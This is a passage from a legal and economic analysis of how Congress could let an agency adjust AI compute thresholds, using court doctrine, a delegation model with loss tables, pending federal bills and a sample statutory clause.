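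The Court rejected this by six to three. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that a numerical limit can be worthless, since a statute letting the FCC collect up to $5 trillion would restrain it less than a good description of the fund's purpose. The word "sufficient" sets both a floor and a ceiling. A friend asked to order sufficient food for five people has not followed instructions if 500 pizzas arrive. Congress had also called the subsidised services an "evolving level", but this did not matter because the FCC still had to apply the same criteria as technology changed.

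A legislature can therefore let an agency set a compute threshold without a floor or ceiling, as long as the statute states what the threshold is for. A wide band with no criteria, such as a power to choose any number between 10^22 and 10^28, would be riskier because it looks a lot like the $5 trillion example.

A standard such as "sufficient to cover models that present catastrophic risk" also adapts to changes in technology better than a numerical band does. But judges can enforce it only against large errors. A court could probably recognise that a threshold 200 times too low covers far more models than the standard allows. It could not tell whether 10^25 or 3 × 10^25 was correct, and would probably accept either if the agency gave good reasons. A drafter who wants tighter control would still need to include numerical limits.

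The Court also approved the FCC's reliance on a private company to prepare the financial projections behind the payments. The FCC reviews the projections, can revise them, and has 14 days to change the resulting rate before it counts as approved. An AI agency could also start from a research group's estimates of training compute if it kept the final decision.

Justice Neil Gorsuch and two other justices dissented and would have required more from Congress, at least for taxes, so the doctrine could still become stricter. The majority repeated that Congress must give more guidance when a power affects the whole economy than when it concerns a narrow technical definition. A threshold that triggers reports from a few dozen developers is close to a narrow technical definition, but one that decides who needs a permit to train a model is not.

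### *Loper Bright* and the major questions doctrine

Since *Loper Bright* (2024), judges have decided for themselves how much power a statute gives an agency. If Congress has clearly delegated a choice, the court determines the limits of that delegation and checks that the agency reasoned sensibly within them. This makes limits on the threshold easier to enforce. An Under Secretary who claimed that the word "increase" in the FRONTIER Act allowed some reductions, or forbade them, would have to persuade the court, which would not have to accept a reading just because it was reasonable.

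It also makes gaps in the statute riskier. An early version of SB 1047 covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. That test would have automatically kept up with better algorithms, but developers would have wanted to know what number it implied each year. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out that if a federal statute used this test without expressly letting an agency set that number, developers could challenge any number the agency announced.

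The major questions doctrine is a further obstacle, because it requires clear authorisation from Congress when an agency claims power over a matter of great economic or political significance. The Supreme Court first named the doctrine in a majority opinion in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), which rejected a rule on carbon emissions from power plants.

An agency that lowers a threshold from 10^26 to 3 × 10^25 under an express power to do so should be fairly safe in court, especially if the law only requires reports. The risk grows if the agency uses a vague power to extend its rules to thousands of companies or to impose a permit system. The Institute for Law and AI paper describes a hypothetical licensing law that lets an agency update the "technical conditions" for coverage. Ten years later, a new kind of AI needs little training compute, and the agency replaces the threshold with a test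 of capabilities. A sceptical court might decide that Congress had not clearly authorised such a large change.

A floor helps the agency defend a lower threshold in court, because it shows how far Congress expected the agency to go. If the statute allows any threshold down to 10^24, a developer would struggle to argue that Congress never considered 10^24. Full delegation formally gives the agency more freedom but makes that argument easier.

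The doctrine can also restrain a captured agency. In *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), the Court relied on it to strike down a student loan cancellation that was based on a power to "waive or modify" loan rules. An agency that used a loosely worded exemption power to release nearly every AI developer from the law's requirements might face the same objection.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh, in a separate opinion in *Consumers' Research*, wrote that the Court had not applied the nondelegation doctrine to national security. Congress might strengthen an AI agency's position by stating that the law protects national security. But a drafter shouldn't rely on one justice's opinion, especially for a law that mostly regulates American companies at home.

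### Wording that survives a lawsuit

These cases suggest four provisions to accompany whatever limits the drafter chooses:

> (1) The Secretary shall set the compute threshold low enough to cover foundation models that present catastrophic risk, and no lower than necessary for that purpose.
>
> (2) A rule that changes the compute threshold must state the Secretary's finding on how fast the compute needed for a given capability is falling, give the evidence, and list the known models that the change would cover or release.
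>
> (3) The Secretary may revise the method of counting operations, but must restate the compute threshold in the same rule so that this Act covers, as nearly as possible, the same known models as before.
>
> (4) If a court holds invalid any limit on the Secretary's power to change the compute threshold, that power ends. The compute threshold then falls to one-quarter of its previous level each June 1 until it reaches 10^24 operations or Congress sets a new threshold.

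Paragraph (1) states a purpose against which a court can judge the threshold, provided that the definition of catastrophic risk isn't circular. Paragraph (2) requires findings specific enough for a judge to check. If the agency found a sixfold yearly saving in compute and then left the threshold unchanged for two years, its inaction would be hard to justify.

Paragraph (3) keeps the agency from moving the threshold by changing how it counts operations. Suppose a model took 8 × 10^25 operations to train and another 4 × 10^25 to generate its training data. If the agency started counting the data and left the threshold at 10^26, the law would cover the model. But if synthetic data typically adds half to a model's total, paragraph (3) would require the agency to restate the threshold as 1.5 × 10^26, and the model would stay outside. To cover it, the agency would have to lower the threshold openly,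 within all the usual limits. The sample lower-only clause was stricter and forbade any counting change that released a covered model. That protects better against capture, but one unusual model could prevent the agency from fixing a bad counting rule.

Paragraph (4) deals with severability, the question of what remains of a statute after a court strikes down part of it. *Chadha* showed that an agency can keep a power after a court strikes down a limit on it. Courts are unlikely to strike down floors and ceilings, but they would strike down a committee veto, and rules that protect an agency's head from dismissal by the President are also open to challenge. Courts normally follow a clause that ends the power if its limits are struck down. The second sentence of paragraph (4) is there because ending the power alone would freeze the threshold, which would give developers who preferred the old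 number a good reason to challenge the limits in court.

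## Comparing complete clauses against capture and obsolescence

Every limit on an agency protects against some mistakes and makes others harder to correct. A ceiling restrains a captured agency, but it also stops an honest one that has good reasons to raise the threshold further. Economists have studied this trade-off since the 1970s, and their simplest model gives a rough way to compare the designs.

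### The delegation model

In the model, one party sets limits and another, which knows more but has somewhat different aims, chooses within them. No payments pass between the two, so the limits are the only means of control. Bengt Holmström set out the problem in a 1977 thesis and in *On the Theory of Delegation* (1984), and Nahum Melumad and Toshiyuki Shibano solved the simple version used here in 1991. In 2008, Ricardo Alonso and Niko Matouschek showed when the best limit is a single unbroken range.

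Manuel Amador and Kyle Bagwell applied the theory to tariffs in 2013. Members of the World Trade Organization promise to keep their tariff on each product at or below a stated ceiling. Each government knows better than its trading partners how much pressure it faces from its own industries, and the ceiling leaves it some room to respond. Amador and Bagwell found that, under certain conditions, no more complicated limit on tariffs would do better.

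To apply the model to compute thresholds, we can put them on a scale where 0 is 10^24 operations, 1 is 10^27, and each increase of 0.1 doubles the number of operations. Congress thinks the right threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, while the agency knows exactly where it is. The loss from a wrong threshold is the square of its distance from the right one. A fourfold error is a distance of 0.2 and gives a loss of 0.04, and a sixteenfold error is a distance of 0.4 and gives a loss of 0.16.

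The agency is partly captured, so it aims too high by a fixed distance b. If Congress delegates fully, the loss is always b^2. If Congress instead fixes the threshold at 0.5 (about 3.2 × 10^25 operations), the average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. Full delegation is better than a fixed number as long as b is below 0.29, which means the agency aims for less than about seven times the right level.

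### The best ceiling

A ceiling c changes the result only when the agency would otherwise exceed it, which happens when the right threshold is above c - b. In those cases the agency stops at c. A single number does best against a range of equally likely values when it sits in the middle of them, so c should be halfway between c - b and 1:

c = (c - b + 1) / 2, which gives c = 1 - b

The more biased the agency, the lower the ceiling should be. Once the bias, b, reaches 0.5, the best ceiling is so low that the agency always sets the threshold there, and Congress could get the same result by writing that number into law.

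The average loss under this ceiling has two parts. When the right threshold is below 1 - 2b, the agency is free to overshoot by b, at a cost of b^2. When the right threshold is between 1 - 2b and 1, the agency sits at the ceiling, and its error is anywhere from b too high to b too low. The average squared error over that range is b^2/3. Weighting the two by how often they occur gives:

(1 - 2b) × b^2 + 2b × b^2/3 = b^2 - (4/3)b^3

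Congress may not know whether the agency will be too lenient or too strict. If the agency aims too low by b, the best floor is b, by the same argument in reverse, and the average loss is the same. Setting both limits does not increase the average loss, because an agency that aims too high never wants to go below b, and one that aims too low never wants to go above 1 - b. The band from b to 1 - b therefore works equally well against capture and overreach.

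Suppose b is 0.2, so a captured agency aims four times too high. The best band runs from 0.2 to 0.8, or from about 4 × 10^24 to 2.5 × 10^26 operations. The table compares this band with the other designs, all with a starting threshold of 0.5. The last column shows the square root of the average loss, converted into operations.

| Design | Average loss | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 0.083 | 7.3 times |
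| Full delegation | 0.040 | 4.0 times |
| Band | 0.029 | 3.3 times |
| Raise-only | 0.067 | 6.0 times |
| Lower-only | 0.056 | 5.2 times |

Both kinds of one-way authority do worse than full delegation, even though the agency is captured. Under raise-only authority, the agency can't go below 0.5 when the right threshold is much lower, which accounts for 0.039 of the 0.067 loss. The other 0.028 comes from overshooting whenever the agency is free to choose. Lower-only authority cuts the loss from overshooting to 0.012, but being unable to go above 0.5 when the right threshold is higher adds 0.044.

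### When Congress knows the direction

These results depend on Congress having no idea which way the right threshold will move. In a law about capability, Congress can expect it to move down, because better algorithms lower it. If the right threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.5, and the starting threshold is still 0.5, every increase is a mistake.

Raise-only authority now has an average loss of 0.094, worse than the 0.083 from a fixed threshold. The agency can't make any of the needed reductions and uses its power only to raise a threshold that is already high. Lower-only authority has the smallest loss of the five designs, 0.029, because it lets the agency follow the right threshold down and prevents the worst overshooting.

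The mirror case is a law aimed at the largest training runs, with an agency that tends to overreach. The right threshold is then between 0.5 and 1, and the agency aims too low. Raise-only authority is best, at 0.029, and lower-only authority is worst, at 0.094. But the agency's bias and the direction of the right threshold need not match in this way, so there are six combinations:

| Right threshold | Agency's bias | Fixed | Full delegation | Band | Raise-only | Lower-only |
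|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere (0 to 1) | Too high | 0.083 | 0.040 | 0.029 | 0.067 | 0.056 |
| Anywhere (0 to 1) | Too low | 0.083 | 0.040 | 0.029 | 0.056 | 0.067 |
| Falling (0 to 0.5) | Too high | 0.083 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.094 | 0.029 |
| Falling (0 to 0.5) | Too low | 0.083 | 0.040 | 0.019 | 0.083 | 0.040 |
| Rising (0.5 to 1) | Too high | 0.083 | 0.040 | 0.019 | 0.040 | 0.083 |
| Rising (0.5 to 1) | Too low | 0.083 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.029 | 0.094 |

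The band never does worse than full delegation. One-way authority beats the band only if Congress correctly predicts both the direction and the bias. If Congress predicts both wrongly, one-way authority is the worst choice in the table.

Congress can also use what it knows about the direction when it sets a band. If the right threshold is between 0 and 0.5 and the agency aims 0.2 too high, the same reasoning gives a best ceiling of 0.3, or about 8 × 10^24 operations. That ceiling reduces the loss to 0.019, which is better than lower-only authority. The ceiling should fall as the plausible range falls.

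Stronger capture changes the ranking. Suppose the agency ignores the evidence and always picks the highest threshold it can, up to the top of the scale, while the right threshold could be anywhere on the scale. The average loss is then 0.333 under full delegation or raise-only authority, 0.173 under the band, and 0.083 under lower-only authority, where the agency leaves the threshold at 0.5. A drafter who expects capture this strong should therefore set the ceiling at or below the starting threshold.

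### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that the agency knows the right threshold exactly, which real agencies don't. Two of the estimates that Ho and colleagues drew from Meta's LLaMA models lead to thresholds that differ by a factor of five after one year. If the agency's estimates are typically wrong by a factor of three, in addition to its bias, the loss under full delegation rises from 0.040 to 0.065. If they are typically wrong by a factor of five, the loss rises to 0.094, and Congress would have done better with a fixed number. A band limits some of these errors near its ends but none in the middle.

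Delay can do even more harm. At a sixfold annual drift, an 18-month rulemaking leaves even an honest agency's new threshold nearly 15 times too high. The resulting loss is 0.15 on this scale, larger than any figure in the six-case table. Shortening the procedure could therefore matter more than choosing the ideal band.

The agency in the model also always acts. If an agency never issues a rule, all five designs work as a fixed threshold, and the band loses its advantage. A captured agency may find inaction more convenient than raising the threshold, since it doesn't have to publish a justification for doing nothing.

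Finally, squared error counts a threshold four times too high and one four times too low as equally bad. In practice, the high threshold is probably worse if the law only requires reports, and the low one may be worse if it requires permits. The difference between 0.029 and 0.040 in the tables is too small to settle a real dispute, but the large gap between guessing the direction correctly and guessing it wrongly would remain under most changes to the assumptions.

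### The designs in five situations

The next table adds the two rules that involve Congress and, instead of average losses, shows what the agency could do. The notice-and-wait row assumes that the agency can otherwise choose any number.

| Design | Algorithms improve, so a capability law needs a lower number | Compute budgets grow, so a law on the largest runs needs a higher number | Capture | Overreach | Congress is deadlocked |
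|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | Becomes too high | Becomes too low | Agency can't raise it | Agency can't lower it | Number stays frozen |
| Full delegation | Agency can follow | Agency can follow | Only the statute's purpose limits increases | Only the statute's purpose limits reductions | Agency can still act |
| Band | Agency can follow down to the floor | Agency can follow up to the ceiling | Increases stop at the ceiling | Reductions stop at the floor | Works until the right number leaves the band |
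| Raise-only | Becomes too high | Agency can follow | No ceiling | Agency can't go below the starting number | Nobody can lower the starting number |
| Lower-only | Agency can follow down to any floor | Becomes too low | Agency can only refuse to act | Reductions stop only at a floor, if there is one | Nobody can go above the starting number |
| Notice-and-wait | Agency can follow after a delay | Agency can follow after a delay | Congress can object but rarely wins | Congress can object but rarely wins | Every change goes through |
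| Approval requirement | Needs a new law | Needs a new law | Agency can't act alone | Agency can't act alone | Number stays frozen |

The designs that best guard against agency capture and overreach tend to do badly when Congress is deadlocked. An approval requirement is an excellent limit on a captured agency while the threshold is right, but within two years it could be keeping in place a threshold that is 36 times too high.

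Deadlock is a realistic assumption. Democrats will take control of Congress in January (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*), and the President is a Republican. If the new majority passed a bill to overturn the administration's change to a threshold, the President would probably veto it. If only a new statute could change the threshold, Congress and the President would also have to agree on any change.

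In comments on the draft of California's expert report, the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) argued that some threshold is necessary but that any threshold will become obsolete. It concluded that being able to update definitions quickly, regularly and easily should be a core concern. That advice fits the first two situations well but doesn't deal with capture, since a procedure that makes updates easy also makes it easy to exempt the industry. In a law about capability, the drafter can resolve most of this conflict by making the threshold quick to lower and slow to raise.

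The same solution fails for a law that targets the largest developers, which is the kind of law David Sacks seems to want. In the post that 24/7 Wall St. republished, Sacks accepts that some ideas in the draft bill with a 10^25 threshold could be reasonable "if limited to true frontier companies". A revenue or spending test would address that complaint where quick reductions would not, and the compute threshold could then follow capability.

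### The SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act

Two bills from the past three weeks would make the choice of any threshold matter more, because they would attach much heavier duties to it than publishing a report. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act on November 19 and the text of a discussion draft on December 2, according to an announcement from Beyer's office carried by Targeted News Service. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to the same news service.

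Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the current bills. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used or released them. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Commerce Department's CAISI could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow or what inputs go into developing them.

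Rep. Sara Jacobs described the bill as "built to adapt as the technology changes" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Nearly every design in the table fits that aim, including those that let the agency only raise the threshold, which is the wrong direction for a law about dangerous capabilities. A better test of any updating clause in the bill is whether it would have let the agency lower the threshold this year, when most new Claude models used fewer than 10^26 operations.

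The evaluators strengthen the case for giving this bill's threshold both a floor and a ceiling. Working inside the companies, they would see how much compute each training run used, so the agency would not have to rely on public estimates that can be wrong by a factor of two. But they might also come to share the outlook of the people they work beside, which is one form of capture, so the threshold needs a low ceiling. It also needs a floor, because CAISI's power over the inputs to AI development would seriously burden a university laboratory or a start-up.

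Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect until 18 months after enactment, which Hashim and colleagues call its biggest problem. At a sixfold drift, the threshold would be badly outdated by then, so the agency should be able to change it during those 18 months. The Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, and those orders should also cover dangerous models below the threshold.

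The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues describe this as a full licensing system that would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. Under such a system, a threshold that is too low makes harmless models wait for a licence, so the floor should be 10^25 operations instead of 10^24, and developers should get at least 90 days' warning of a reduction in the threshold.

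Like the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act relies on independent verification organisations instead of having the government test models itself. Those organisations would presumably get more business if the law covered more models. An agency that listened mainly to them might set the threshold too low, so Congress shouldn't assume that pressure will come only from developers who want a higher threshold.

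Neither bill overrides stronger state laws, and neither does Representative Lori Trahan's revised version of the FRONTIER Act, according to Hashim and colleagues. This helps protect against capture in Washington, because SB 53 could still cover models that a higher federal threshold exempted. But SB 53's threshold is fixed, so it would not cover a dangerous model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations.

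### A combined clause

The following clause is for an AI capability law that mainly requires reports and defines catastrophic risk without mentioning the compute threshold. The clause combines a floor and ceiling for the threshold, a limit on the size of each change, a waiting period for increases, and a default that applies if the agency does nothing.

> (1) The compute threshold is 10^26 operations. By March 1 of each year, starting with the first March 1 that is at least six months after enactment, the Secretary shall publish a rule that lowers, keeps or raises it. The compute threshold must be low enough to cover foundation models that present catastrophic risk, and no lower than that purpose requires.
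>
> (2) The Secretary may not set the compute threshold below a floor of 10^24 operations or above a ceiling that starts at 10^26 operations. The ceiling falls by half on each June 1 after the first deadline in paragraph (1), until it reaches the floor. If the compute threshold is above the new ceiling, it falls to that ceiling.
>
> (3) A rule may not set the compute threshold below one-tenth, or above twice, the number in force 12 months before the Secretary publishes the rule.
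>
> (4) A rule that raises the compute threshold takes effect 180 days after the Secretary publishes it and sends Congress a report. The report must name the known models that the rule would release and explain why they do not present catastrophic risk. The Secretary may withdraw the rule during those 180 days without notice and comment. A rule that lowers the compute threshold takes effect after 30 days, notwithstanding section 801(a)(3) of title 5, United States Code, and applies to models whose training begins after it takes effect.
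>
> (5) If the Secretary has no rule for the year in force or pending on June 1, the compute threshold falls to one-quarter of its previous level, but not below the floor. The Secretary may keep or raise the compute threshold only after testing models trained with between one-quarter and all of the proposed number of operations, and finding that they do not present catastrophic risk. If a court sets that finding aside, the compute threshold becomes the number that this paragraph would have produced without the finding.
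>
> (6) The Secretary may not exempt a class of models or developers. A rule that changes the method of counting operations must restate the compute threshold, the floor and the ceiling so that each covers, as nearly as possible, the same known models as before.

Paragraph (1) requires a rule every year, so a court can order the Secretary to publish one. It also states a purpose that the court can use to judge the number. By contrast, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), the July version of the FRONTIER Act set 180-day deadlines for three other sets of rules but allowed the Under Secretary to increase the thresholds without requiring it.

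Paragraph (2) initially sets the ceiling at the statutory number, so even a completely captured agency can't exempt more models than the statute did. The ceiling then falls because the plausible range for the right threshold is falling. Halving it each year is deliberately cautious, since even the lowest of the three LLaMA estimates implies a fourfold fall. After two years the ceiling is 2.5 × 10^25. The delegation model gives the same ceiling if the right threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 10^24 to 10^26 and the agency aims for a threshold four times too high.

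Paragraph (3) lets the Secretary's first rule cut the threshold to 10^25, which Anthropic now recommends, but no further. It also gives the agency time to correct a mistake. Suppose the threshold drops from 10^26 to 10^25. For the next 12 months, the limit on increases is still based on 10^26, so the Secretary can publish a rule that undoes as much of the cut as the ceiling allows. After that, each increase can at most double the threshold. The clause measures from the date of publication because otherwise the 180-day wait would use up half of the correction period.

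Under paragraph (4), only increases must wait for Congress. The power to withdraw an increase matters when a new administration takes over, but the Secretary could misuse it by publishing an increase in February to meet the deadline and withdrawing it in May. Paragraph (5) prevents this by making compliance depend on whether a rule is in force or pending on June 1.

The test requirement in paragraph (5) is the weakest part of the clause, because a captured agency could choose easy tests and a court may be reluctant to second-guess them. The ceiling therefore falls even if the agency's findings survive every lawsuit. The last sentence of paragraph (5) removes the reward for stalling in court. If judges reject a finding two years after the agency used it to keep the threshold at 10^26, the threshold falls to 6.3 × 10^24, the level it would have reached after two years of automatic cuts.

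Paragraph (6) restates the floor and ceiling as well as the threshold. If counting the compute used to generate synthetic training data raised a typical model's total by half, an unchanged floor of 10^24 would reach models a third smaller than Congress intended.

The next table tracks the clause over three years, assuming that the right threshold starts at 10^26 and falls sixfold a year. It leaves out the waiting periods.

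| Agency | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Right | Right | 2.2 times too high |
| Silent | 1.5 times too high | 2.3 times too high | 3.4 times too high |
| Captured, always at the highest lawful number | 3 times too high | 9 times too high | 27 times too high |
| Overreaching, always at the lowest lawful number | 1.7 times too low | 2.8 times too low | 2.2 times too high |
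| None, with a fixed threshold | 6 times too high | 36 times too high | 216 times too high |

The captured agency still does a lot of damage, but it would have done eight times as much by the third year if the ceiling had stayed at 10^26. Making the ceiling fall faster would reduce the damage but lead to a larger error if progress slowed. If algorithms stopped improving, the clause would force even an honest agency to set the threshold eight times too low after three years, and Congress would have to intervene.

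By the third year, the floor is the main remaining problem. It is 2.2 times too high at a sixfold drift and 80 times too high at a twentyfold drift. Congress could prepare for this by setting a floor of 10^23 operations for the duty to report safety incidents, which is a light burden for a careful developer, and a floor of 10^24 for the heavier duties.

For a law aimed at the largest training runs, the band should lie above the starting threshold, and 60 days is a long enough wait for increases. The threshold should not rise automatically when the agency misses a deadline, because a captured agency could then exempt developers by doing nothing. Leaving the threshold unchanged is safer. Smaller developers would have to file extra reports, but that would give them a reason to press the agency for a rule.
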